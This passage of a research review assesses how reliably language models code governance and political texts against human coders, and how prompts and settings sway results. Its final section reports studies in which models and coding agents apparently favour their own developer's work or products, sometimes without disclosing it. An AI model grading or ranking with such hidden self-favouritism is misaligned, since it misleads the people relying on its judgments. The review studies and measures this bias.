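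The prompt described each score in only a few words and gave no worked examples. Semitsu and colleagues think this probably contributed to the gap, and they recommend using the system to produce drafts for people to review. The trial is better evidence about the effects of a loosely defined scale than about the limits of language models. All five models were open-weight, and the smallest had about 27 billion parameters, so the results provide little information about the strongest commercial models.

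*AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Bhaladhare, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, comes closest to a compliance audit. Bhaladhare turned several standards, including the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, into 30 controls that an organization can provide evidence for. A model scored the maturity of each control from 0 to 5 for three invented organizations, for a total of 90 assessments. The weakest organization received a compliance score of 23% and the strongest 71%, in line with the maturity levels Bhaladhare had given them.

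Two human assessors agreed with each other on 65 of 90 assessments (72.2%), and the model agreed with their consensus on 73 of 90 (81.1%). The first figure compares one assessor with the other, while the second compares the model with a consensus built from both assessors' scores, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model did better than the assessors. If the assessors settled each of their 25 disagreements by adopting one assessor's score, they matched the consensus on 86% of assessments on average, which is more than the model did.

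Both percentages also measure raw agreement, which chance inflates when many scores are zeros and ones, as they will be for an organization at 23%. The evidence was synthetic, and a real company's files are likely to be longer, messier and written to make a good impression. The model was clearly not guessing, but the trial does not show that it can replace an assessor.

### Coarse and fine codes

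In these trials, agreement generally fell as codes became finer, for people as well as models. None of the trials isolates the cause, because the finer codes also came with different measures, different passages or a less finished codebook. A team that already has two sets of codes for the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy could merge them into the taxonomy's seven broader domains and recalculate agreement. If agreement rose sharply, most disagreements would be between risks in the same domain, such as disinformation and fraud, which both fall under malicious use. An auditor could then report the domains with some confidence and treat the detailed codes as provisional.

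Models can still be unreliable on coarse codes. Adoption, harm and governance failure are all yes/no questions, yet models marked each of them as present too often. Governance documents and annual reports contain many passages that nearly qualify: plans to use AI, harms that might happen, and rules that are meant to work. The Observatory's model did better on risk, perhaps because fewer passages nearly qualified. An auditor who wants to predict where a model will fail should therefore look at what the codebook excludes and include many such passages in the test.

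Coarse codes also support fewer findings. Saeri and colleagues needed only the first of their two stages to find that 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledge no AI risk. They needed the second to find that 85% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledge discrimination but only 15% acknowledge misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones. The second finding is arguably more useful to a regulator. The sample has at most 15 such developers, and the percentages are consistent with 11 and 2 companies out of 13, in which case a single changed code would move either figure by almost 8 points. A person can read every supporting passage for a sample this small, and in that study a person did. By contrast, Hung and colleagues' counts for 684 documents rely on codes that a model assigned and people have only spot-checked.

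## Comparisons with human coders on political and legal texts

Political scientists tested language models on policy texts two years before the first governance trial. In *Multiclass Classification of Policy Documents with Large Language Models*, Gunes and Florczak (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sort the titles of 11,300 US congressional bills into 21 policy topics, such as health and agriculture, plus a category for private bills. Human research assistants had already coded the titles, and the study treated their codes as the gold standard. GPT-4 matched the human code on 69% of titles and GPT-3.5 on 63%. The two models agreed with each other on about 65% of titles, and 83% of those shared codes matched the human ones. Gunes and Florczak therefore suggested accepting the codes on which both models agreed and giving the remaining titles to people. This would save a lot of work, but 17% of the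 unreviewed codes would still conflict with the human ones. The study also had only one human code per title, so it could not measure how often a second person would have disagreed with the first.

### Fourteen studies coded again

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared models with several human coders at once. From each of 14 published political science studies, they took one concept that a coder could mark as present or absent, and they drew 100 texts at random. The concepts included negative campaigning in messages from a laboratory election, fiscal policy in World Bank loan conditions, and emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches. Thirteen of the studies came from three leading journals. They added the fourteenth, on UN speeches that present climate change as a security threat, because that concept was unlikely to have appeared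 often in the models' training data.

Every coder on a task used the same codebook. GPT-5.5 drafted most of it from the published article, and the team checked the draft against the article. Thirteen models coded the texts, ranging from Mistral 7B, a small model released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The three human coders were the authors, all doctoral students at Harvard. They worked separately and did not discuss hard cases, so that they would have no information the models lacked. The team also recruited 165 crowd workers online, each of whom coded 20 texts from one study.

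The table shows average agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, with tasks grouped by how well the three human coders agreed. The model averages exclude Mistral 7B, which did clearly worse.

| Tasks | Human and human | Model and human |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with human alpha above 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Seven with human alpha below 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

The averages combine tasks with very different levels of agreement. Human alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where the three coders agreed no better than chance. Crowd workers agreed with the three coders much less than the models did.

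Models also had trouble with the same texts as people. Nakamura and colleagues compared each model's codes with those of one of three human coders. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched that coder 89% of the time where the other two coders agreed, but 66% where they disagreed. On the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. When two coders disagree about a yes/no code, the third coder's answer is always the majority answer. The models therefore matched the human majority on about two thirds of the texts where the other two disagreed, compared with the half expected from guessing.

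Specialists showed the same pattern. For two of the studies, five political scientists with relevant expertise coded 20 texts per study, half chosen because the models agreed on them and half because the models disagreed. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first group and only 60% of the time on the second. Forty texts is a small sample, but the drop is large. Since expertise did not remove the disagreements, this is good evidence that many of them come from the text or the codebook.

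To test whether the codebook was at fault, Nakamura and colleagues revised it for one task, which asked whether advice from US officials during Cold War crises discussed an adversary's domestic politics. They wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the human coders. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

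The human coders' improvement probably overstates the effect of the new codebook, since the same three people wrote its rules and then recoded the same 100 texts. But most of the recent models also improved, and they had no memory of the texts, so the new codebook clearly helped. This is encouraging for governance audits, where Saeri and colleagues had to drop their detailed mitigation codes because the categories were too hard to tell apart.

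### Equal agreement and equal accuracy

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" as coders, and that there is little reason to prefer people on coding quality alone. Their data support this fairly well for agreement, but less well for accuracy, which is what an auditor needs to know about.

The human benchmark was low. By the usual cut-offs, the three coders were reliable on only one of the 14 tasks and reliable enough for tentative conclusions on two more. On the other 11, their alpha was below 0.667, so the models were mostly matching human coding that a content analyst would have sent back for revision. Rare codes partly explain the low alphas. In four studies, fewer than 14% of the codes were positive, and alpha stayed below 0.45 even though raw agreement was above 85%.

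Lack of training may also explain some of the disagreement. The coders had no practice round and never reconciled their differences, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. But their additional tests suggest that this matters less than it seems. They repeated the exercise on two studies that had published their instructions and the codes of several coders. The original teams had alphas of 0.45 and 0.56, while the three authors reached 0.51 and 0.55.

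The main tests also used only yes/no codes, which are easier than choosing from a list. A further test used 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan, such as riots and assassinations. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original codes at 0.64 and 0.67, while the authors, three political scientists, agreed at 0.46. The yes/no format therefore cannot explain all of the models' success, although the texts were short summaries written by the original coders, which probably made the intended code easier to recover.

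The most important difficulty is that two coders can agree equally well with a third and still differ a lot in accuracy. Suppose that every text has a correct code, that "yes" is correct for half of them, and that coders make mistakes independently and equally often in both directions. If one coder is right on a share $a$ of the texts and another on a share $b$, then their expected alpha is approximately

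$$\alpha = (2a - 1)(2b - 1)$$

Two human coders whose agreement has an alpha of 0.61 would each be right about 89% of the time. A model whose alpha with them was 0.47 would be right about 80% of the time, making nearly twice as many mistakes. With an alpha of 0.64, it would be right about 91% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues count this whole range as comparable to human coding.

For the less reliable tasks, the same calculation estimates accuracy at about 76% for people and between 77% and 92% for models. The models could be more accurate, since they don't have the lapses in attention that a person may have by the ninetieth text. But if models and people misread a passage in the same way, their agreement rises without either becoming more accurate, and the formula then overestimates the models' accuracy.

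The dispute is partly about whether human labels should be the standard. When a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text may support both codes. Nakamura and colleagues are right that a comparison with a single set of human labels cannot distinguish these cases. They propose that people review the texts on which models disagree, and that researchers report bounds on their results to account for texts that remain ambiguous.

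Even if people make as many mistakes as models, there is still a reason to keep a human standard for audits, because people decide what a code is for and other people will read the findings. If auditors report that eight companies promise outside testing, the claim is true only if those companies' words amount to such a promise, both as the codebook defines it and as a reader would understand it. The right standard is therefore the considered judgment of someone who knows the codebook well, rather than one coder's quick first reading.

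### Scores for whole manifestos

Most of the texts in those 14 studies were short. *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on whole party manifestos, some more than 150 pages long. The study used 235 manifestos in 21 languages and covered six issues, including economic policy, immigration and the environment. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a summary of 300 to 400 words on what a manifesto said about an issue. Each model then scored all three summaries on a seven-point scale, once with examples in the prompt and once without. The team averaged the resulting scores, up to 18 for each issue in a manifesto.

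Benoit and colleagues compared these averages with country specialists' survey ratings of the same parties. For most issues the correlation was high, often 0.87 to 0.92. To see how high a correlation they could reasonably expect, they split each country's specialists into two random groups and correlated the groups' averages, repeating this 1,000 times. The typical result was about 0.90, so on most issues the models agreed with the specialists about as well as two groups of specialists agreed with each other.

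This result is strong evidence that the models can rank parties, but weaker evidence that their individual codes are accurate. Averaging 18 scores removes much of the random error in a single score. A correlation also does not detect constant bias, so it would be perfect even if the models placed every party exactly one point too far to the right. Benoit and colleagues checked for bias and found that the models' and specialists' scores had similar distributions on four of the six issues. But an auditor deciding whether one company meets one requirement cannot rely on an average over 235 documents.

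The exceptions were decentralization and, to a lesser extent, the environment. On decentralization, different models' scores correlated highly with each other, though less than on other issues, but less well with the specialists' ratings. Benoit and colleagues argue that the models' scores reflected the text. Almost every manifesto supports some decentralization, and human coders who labeled the same manifestos sentence by sentence also found hardly any opposition to it. The surveys had asked specialists to judge parties from everything they knew, and the specialists evidently knew of parties that favored central control but didn't say so openly.

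The same can happen in an audit of written commitments. A model that ignores a company's reputation is then coding correctly, and an expert who marks the company down for past conduct is using a different definition.

Benoit and colleagues also compare the consistency of models and human coders. Agreement between models was typically 0.90 or above on four issues, while earlier experiments with trained people who coded manifesto sentences had found reliabilities of only 0.3 to 0.5. The gap is large, but the tasks differ. The people assigned single sentences to categories from a long list, whereas the models placed short, focused summaries on a scale, where a near miss counts as partial agreement.

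When a manifesto did not mention an issue, Claude and Gemini tended to note only that it was absent. GPT-4o more often added a position inferred from the party's general ideology, and that position then received a score. This may be reasonable when estimating where a party stands, but in a compliance check it would credit a company with a commitment it never made.

### When models agree with each other more than with people

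Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, studied texts that resemble governance documents more than manifestos do. Many software projects now keep files of standing instructions for AI coding agents, which include mandatory rules, prohibitions and exceptions. Zarzycki found such files in 6,006 popular projects and had Anthropic's Claude models code their contents.

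Zarzycki also compared the models' codes with those from an earlier study, whose human coders had labeled 324 instruction files with 16 types of instruction. Cohen's kappa was 0.67 to 0.80 between models, but only 0.46 to 0.52 between models and people. Zarzycki also coded 60 individual statements before seeing the models' codes. Excluding plain references such as commands and links, Zarzycki and the models agreed on whether a statement was a description or a rule 82 to 83% of the time. They agreed on which of ten subject areas it belonged to only 43 to 50% of the time.

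These results do not prove that the models were wrong. Only Zarzycki coded the 60 statements, and two people might have agreed with each other no better than Zarzycki and the models did. In that case the findings would fit those of Nakamura and colleagues. The models in the census also came from a single company and had devised the list of subject areas, which could make them unusually consistent with each other. Having devised the list cannot explain their consistency on the 16 instruction types, however, because people devised those. Zarzycki draws the modest and well-supported conclusion that high agreement among models gives limited assurance that people would accept the codes.

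Different models can make the same mistakes because they learn the usual meanings of words from overlapping collections of text and receive the same codebook, with the same gaps. Shared errors are therefore most likely where a codebook departs from common usage. The topic list that Gunes and Florczak used puts abortion under civil rights and veterans' affairs under defense, but in early tests GPT-4 sometimes put them under health and social welfare. Another model might well do the same, as might a person who had not studied the list.

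Shared errors are hard to notice because they raise measured agreement. Suppose two models each give the wrong yes/no code to 20 of 100 texts. The table shows what happens as more of their errors fall on the same texts.

| Texts that both models get wrong | Agreement between the models | Agreed codes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (as expected if errors are independent) | 68% | 6% |
| 10 | 80% | 12.5% |
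| 20 | 100% | 20% |

Each model's accuracy is the same in all three rows. As the overlap grows, the models agree more often, but the codes they agree on become less trustworthy, so an auditor who saw only the agreement column would prefer the row where those codes are least trustworthy.

Gunes and Florczak's results show signs of such overlap. If the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been independent and spread evenly over the topics, both models would have chosen the same wrong topic for fewer than 1% of titles. Instead, they chose the same topic as each other, but a different one from the human coders, for about 11%. Some topics are easy to confuse, and some of the human codes were probably wrong, so not all of the 11% is shared model error. But comparing the two models with each other would not have caught any of the errors they shared.

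Agreement among models can also hide ambiguity. Texts that divided the three human coders in Nakamura and colleagues' study tended to divide the 13 models too, but less evenly. The people split 2 to 1 on these texts, while the models' average disagreement was equivalent to a vote of about 11 to 2. People who review only the texts on which models disagree strongly will miss some that would have divided human coders.

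### The kappas in "The Law of Stop"

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how harmful AI systems are halted, reports kappas of 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for agreement between Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The texts were news and other reports on 1,400 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI. The article also surveys forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks, but the kappas do not cover that survey. They are therefore no evidence of how well a model codes laws or agrees with human coders.

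The figures are still useful as a measure of how hard the questions were. Perez's models gave the same answer for 91% of incidents when asked whether AI was central to the harm, 80% when asked what (if anything) stopped the system, and 60% when asked whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez notes that kappa is low relative to these percentages partly because most incidents had the same code, "no stop."

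Perez's pilot results were better than those on the full collection, where kappa for coding what stopped the system was 0.46. Over three rounds of trial coding, it had risen from 0.23 to 0.77 as Perez added rules for borderline cases, and the last round used fresh incidents. But Perez had only 80 incidents for developing the codebook, so the pilot figure was imprecise, and a larger collection was bound to contain kinds of cases that the pilots had not.

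Perez also checked for shared errors by reviewing 24 incidents on which both models had agreed, and changed the code in five. Perez had deliberately picked difficult and high-stakes incidents, so the share of changed codes would probably be lower across the whole collection. The review shows that two models from rival companies, working separately, can agree on a code that an expert rejects.

Sometimes the codebook produces the agreement between models. Perez instructed the models to treat harms from deepfakes and similar content as cases where the law was missing, even if the technology was inadequate too. One of the article's main findings is that the missing element was legal or institutional in 506 of the 632 incidents in which a stop was possible but absent. Both models cited the deepfake rule in their reasons for 249 of those 506. Perez discloses this and warns that the finding depends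 heavily on the rule. Perez also repeated the main analysis on the 677 incidents that both models had coded identically and got similar results. This check protects well against random errors, but it cannot reveal a questionable rule, because two models that follow the same rule will agree.

### What is different about governance texts

The results on political texts carry over best to codes that record a passage's topic. Deciding whether a loan condition concerns fiscal policy is much like deciding whether a paragraph concerns cybersecurity. Codes that record what a document requires are harder, and three features of governance texts make it risky to assume that a model will apply these codes equally well.

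One difference is text length. Gunes and Florczak's models coded titles, and most of Nakamura and colleagues' texts were short extracts. Benoit and colleagues used long documents, but when their models scored manifestos directly instead of from summaries, the results were substantially worse and the models far more often found no position on an issue. In many of these cases, the models had missed a position that was in the text. Summaries reduced this problem for party positions, which a manifesto usually expresses in several places. A legal exception may appear only once, and a summary that omits it can reverse the code.

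Cross-references can also affect how a provision should be coded. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission "may request" that a company withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the market. A coder who read only that article could reasonably mark the measure as voluntary for the company. Perez counts it as binding because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company that does not comply. None of the tests with human coders required a model to combine two distant provisions like these, so they provide little evidence of how often it would succeed.

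Many duties are also conditional. Under Article 26 of the same act, an organization that uses a high-risk AI system must suspend its use if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, as defined in Article 79. To code this duty fully, a coder has to identify who must act, what triggers the duty, what action is required and which definition applies. A coder who got each of these right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 66% of the time. A yes/no code such as "requires suspension" avoids this problem but doesn't distinguish this duty from an unconditional one.

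A small difference in a provision's conditions can decide whether it counts. Two Chinese regulations in Perez's survey use similar wording about limiting functions or stopping services to users. Perez counts the provision that applies when the service itself poses a major security threat, but excludes the one that applies when a user breaks the law, because that provision leaves the service running for everyone else. A model that judged the two provisions by their shared vocabulary would give them the same code, and a second model could easily agree.

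## Experiments that change the prompt, the settings or the model

Two auditors can give language models the same codebook and documents and still get different codes. A codebook leaves many decisions open, including which model to use, how to phrase the rest of the prompt, and whether the model sees passages one at a time or in batches. Most of these decisions have several reasonable options, and an auditor often tries only one.

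A language model answers by calculating a probability for each possible next word, given everything in the prompt. An ordinary change of wording will not alter the code if "yes" has a probability of 99%, but a small change can reverse it if "yes" has 55% and "no" has 45%. The table lists the main choices and how each can affect a borderline passage.

| Choice | How it can change a code |
|---|---|
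| Wording of the rules | "Mentions outside testing" admits more passages than "commits to outside testing" |
| Order of the codes | The model may use some parts of a long codebook more than others, so a passage that fits two codes can go to either |
| Examples | A borderline example shows where the line is, but the model may also match later passages to its vocabulary |
| Scale | Each extra step adds another boundary for passages to fall near |
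| Several questions in one prompt | The first answer becomes part of the text from which the model produces the second |
| Several passages in one prompt | The model may judge a passage relative to its neighbors |
| A request for confidence | The request is part of the prompt, so it can change the code as well as add a number to it |
| Temperature | At 0 the model always picks the most probable word, while at 1 it picks at random according to the probabilities |
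| Model | Models differ in how readily they say "yes" |

### Repeating a prompt and changing it

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these effects together. Seven models labeled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, three times each. The designs used the same definitions but varied whether the two questions shared a prompt and in which order, whether tweets came one at a time or in batches of six, and whether the model had to state its confidence.

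The median kappa was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design, 0.76 when the same model used a different design, and 0.54 between models and the majority human label. An auditor who runs the same prompt twice and gets nearly the same codes has therefore learned little about whether another reasonable prompt would produce them.

The differences did not cancel out in the totals. Between 14.5% and 53.0% of the same tweets were labelled hate speech, depending on the model and the design. The model mattered most, as it had in the Japan AI Safety Institute's trial. Averaged over all designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of tweets hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%. Batching lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, and asking for confidence raised it by 2.3. These averages are of little use for correcting a particular model's results, because the effects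 differ between models. Batching raised the hate speech count for three models and lowered it for four.

Human coding also depends on the design of the task. People had labeled the same tweets under five versions of the instructions and layout, and the standard deviation of the resulting shares was about 3 percentage points, compared with almost 6 across the models' task designs. Hate speech is more a matter of opinion than many governance codes, so results would probably vary less for an auditor coding for outside testing. It is less clear that judging whether a framework addresses a risk "well" or only "moderately" is easier than labeling hate speech.

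A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which codes are unstable. Reiter and colleagues found that it tracked agreement with the model's own repeat runs more closely than agreement with people. Batching also lowered average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 points, although the tweets were identical. A project that keeps only codes above a confidence threshold, as the AI Risk Observatory did, may therefore keep a different set of codes if the prompt changes.

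Run-to-run variation at fixed settings depends heavily on the model. Nakamura and colleagues had seven open-weight models code each text from their 14 studies ten times at temperature 1, and counted the texts whose code changed at least once. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Changed, where people agreed | Changed, where people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13% | 31% |
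| Mistral 7B | 12% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% | 6% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 1% | 2% |

Running GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly is an easy way to find passages that need a human reader. This hardly works with Gemma 3-27B, which nearly always repeated its answer, even on texts that people had disagreed about.

Auditors often set the temperature to 0 to make codes repeatable. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that this hides the model's uncertainty without reducing it. A passage with a 55% probability of "yes" will get a "yes" in every run, just like a passage with 99%. A temperature of 0 also doesn't guarantee identical results. Messing cites tests in which differences in computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

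### Which parts of a prompt matter

A common piece of advice on writing prompts is to give the model a role, such as "You are an expert in AI policy." Nakamura and colleagues tested this and five other prompt components by switching each one on or off in every combination. They ran the resulting 64 prompts per study through all seven open-weight models. The figures show how many percentage points each component added to average agreement with the three human coders.

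| Component | Added agreement |
|---|---|
| Explicit classification rules | 3.1 |
| Standardized wording of the labels | 1.6 |
| Role | 1.3 |
| Definition of the topic | 0.6 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 0.6 |
| Description of the study and its data | 0.3 |

Explicit rules helped more than twice as much as giving the model a role, so an auditor would probably gain more from a rule such as "a plan to arrange outside testing does not count" than from any description of the model's expertise. All these gains were small, however, and none of the seven models had more than 27 billion parameters, so stronger models may respond differently.

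For six of the seven models, answers varied more across the 64 prompts on texts that people had also disagreed about. With GPT-OSS-20B, in the studies where people were more reliable, the average variation was equivalent to a split of about 63 prompts to 1 on texts where people agreed and 58 to 6 where they did not. Much of the sensitivity to wording therefore comes from passages that the codebook does not make clear how to code, and clearer rules should reduce it.

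A fault in a prompt can distort results far more than a change of phrasing. In one of Messing's experiments, models answered multiple-choice questions under four versions of a prompt, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so models gave longer answers, many of which were cut off by the output limit. Scoring these as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from about 3% to 70%. An auditor whose software records every unreadable answer as "not mentioned" could make the same mistake and take those answers for gaps in the documents.

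### Whether the model follows the codebook

A codebook may define a code more narrowly than the everyday meaning of its name. For instance, one dataset of political events counts a rally in support of a politician as a protest, while another explicitly excludes it. A model that relies on the usual meaning of "protest" will code such rallies the same way for both datasets, so it will miscode them for at least one.

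Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on codebooks for US protests, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. Their simplest test was to reverse or shuffle the order of the categories, which should not affect any code. It changed some codes for all four models.

Three further tests, which they ran on two of the models, used texts that people had already coded:

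- **Generic labels.** The researchers replaced each name with a neutral one such as "LABEL_1," so that only the definition showed what the category meant.
- **Swapped labels.** They attached each name to another category's definition. A model that follows the codebook should now give the label "riot" to whatever the definition under that name describes.
- **An arbitrary exclusion.** They added a rule that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added "And we also support elephants" to the document. The model should drop the category only when both the rule and the sentence are present. To pass, it had to answer correctly with both, with neither, and with each one alone.

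Both models did worse with generic and swapped labels, and both did poorly on the exclusion test. Halterman and Keith read some of one model's answers and found the same problem in ordinary use. The model coded a manifesto sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook says the category "excludes education." It also called an event a rally because the article used that word, although the event fitted the definition of a demonstration. At one step in a series of trials that removed parts of the codebook, deleting the definitions and leaving only the names improved the model's score.

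These were small models from 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones. In the later study by Nakamura and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original codes for political violence in Pakistan better than the three authors did. But high agreement does not show that a model applies the definitions, since most passages get the same code under the definition and the everyday meaning. Only passages that would get different codes can show whether it does.

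The problem may persist in newer models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the code "governance failure" too often in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's project. The team could test whether the code's name is responsible by changing it to a neutral name such as "Risk 6.5", keeping the definition, and coding the same documents again. If the count fell sharply, the model had been relying on the name. This test would take little effort and no human labels, although people would need to read some of the changed codes to confirm that they had improved.

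### How often reasonable choices lead to wrong conclusions

A changed code matters most when it changes what an auditor reports. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 37 labeling tasks from 21 published social science datasets, which included tweets, news articles and party manifestos. Eighteen models, ranging from 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o, labeled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

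The team then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one of two groups of texts from the same task. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran a regression on the human labels to get a reference answer, then checked the answer from the same regression on a model's labels against it. They counted a difference as real if its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance, was below 0.05.

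| Model | Found a difference that the human labels did not show | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Stronger models made fewer errors, but with diminishing gains. In the Llama family, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the error rate by almost 14 percentage points, while going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by only 5. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size of that difference was off by 40% on average.

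Results close to the significance threshold were the least trustworthy. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a significant difference almost 70% of the time. Some of this is unavoidable, since a few changed labels can move a p-value from 0.051 to 0.049, which the study counts as a wrong conclusion. But error rates remained substantial for results far from the threshold, where a few changed labels are less likely to be the cause.

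Error rates also varied widely by task, from as low as 5% for detecting humor to above 65% for some models on political ideology. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 0.93 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but still led to the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. This can happen when a model's few errors fall mostly in one of the two groups being compared. For example, a model might miss more commitments in translated frameworks than in those written in English.

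Prompt choices, such as adding examples or writing a longer prompt, accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the team's statistical model explained. The prompt may still matter, because the analysis held label accuracy constant and so left out any benefit that a better prompt brings by improving accuracy. A type of prompt can also change many individual conclusions, some for the better and some for the worse, with almost no effect on average.

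A dishonest researcher could exploit such changes to get a false result. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Even when they allowed only the seven best models, it was possible to invent or hide a difference about 70% of the time.

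These percentages partly reflect the number of attempts. Eighteen models and five prompts make 90 combinations, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 99%. In an audit, a consultant working for one company could score a dozen frameworks 90 times and publish the version in which the client came first, and the chosen prompt would not look suspicious. The best defense is to fix the model and prompt before seeing any results and to report every combination tried, as Baumann and colleagues recommend.

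Their error rates probably overstate the risk with today's best models. GPT-4o was the strongest model they tested, and they limited answers to 20 tokens (a few words), which left no room for reasoning. They also removed texts on which the annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as free of error. They found that statistical corrections based on a sample of human labels could reduce false positives, but the corrected analyses missed more real differences.

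### Uncertainty that more documents do not remove

Suppose an auditor reports that 20% of passages mention a risk and adds a confidence interval. The usual formula accounts for the chance that another sample of passages would have given a different percentage. It does not account for the chance that another prompt or model would have. Messing sets out a fuller calculation, which in simplified form is

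$$\text{variance of the estimate} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{models}}}{M}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance due to one source, and $N$, $V$ and $M$ are the numbers of texts, prompts and models. The full version adds terms for combinations, such as a prompt that affects one model more than another. Coding more texts shrinks only the first term. With one prompt and one model, the other two remain at full size however many documents the auditor codes.

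The intervals below assume that the 20% figure varies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points when the prompt and model change. That is about half of what Reiter and colleagues found for task design alone.

| Passages coded | Usual 95% interval | Interval including prompt and model | How often the usual interval contains the average over prompts and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | ±3.9 points | ±7.1 points | 72% |
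| 10,000 | ±0.8 points | ±5.9 points | 20% |

The larger study's interval is much narrower but far more likely to miss the right value. Messing found the same pattern in real data, using models to judge which of two chatbot answers was better and treating the average over three models and five prompts as the right value. With one model and one prompt, the usual 95% interval worked reasonably well for 100 comparisons but contained that average only 78% of the time for 2,000. The experiment shows how badly one setup can represent a panel of setups, but it doesn't show whether the panel itself is correct.

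In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In the safety application, three models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. The choice of model, including its interactions with the responses and the prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance, while prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. An auditor is therefore likely to learn more from adding a second model than from adding a second paraphrase of the prompt. Messing estimates that using three models and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeat runs would raise the cost to 120 times the original and reduce the error only slightly more.

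Governance audits often code every available document, as Hung and colleagues did with AGORA's US federal documents. Such a study has no sampling error in the ordinary sense, so a confidence interval may reasonably seem unnecessary. The prompt and the model still introduce uncertainty, which readers can't judge from a count alone.

### Whether a model favors its own developer

Choosing a model to code AI companies' documents poses a problem, because one of those companies may have developed the model. Saeri and colleagues, for example, used an OpenAI model to code a sample that included developers of general-purpose AI. None of the studies below tested whether a model codes its own developer's policy documents more generously, but several tested related tasks.

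The closest experiment is in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which asked coding agents to grade a file of text responses, all written by the same model but labeled as the work of different ones. Anthropic's Claude Code scored responses labeled as Claude Opus 3's higher than those labeled as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's Codex did the opposite on one of two datasets. The agents mostly gave no sign that the labels had influenced them. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

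Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about AI companies, using 25 prompts, and scored how favorable each response was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favorable to their own company than to others, but the study found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The largest effect, for xAI, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean total praise for its own company and total criticism of the rest. In Dubash and Friedler (2026), *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, models ranked their own companies' products about 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justified.

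Other experiments found no bias toward a model's own name or company. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four models scored cybersecurity plans whose authors' names had been switched. Over 108 comparisons, seeing their own name on a plan made no difference to their scores on average. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that Claude Code and Codex did not rate code from their own company more favorably.

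The bias therefore seems to depend on the task and the model, and it is often small where it exists. A small bias could still reorder companies in a ranking as close as SaferAI's. A strict codebook that requires a quotation for every score should allow less favoritism than an open discussion of a news story, but nobody has measured how much less.

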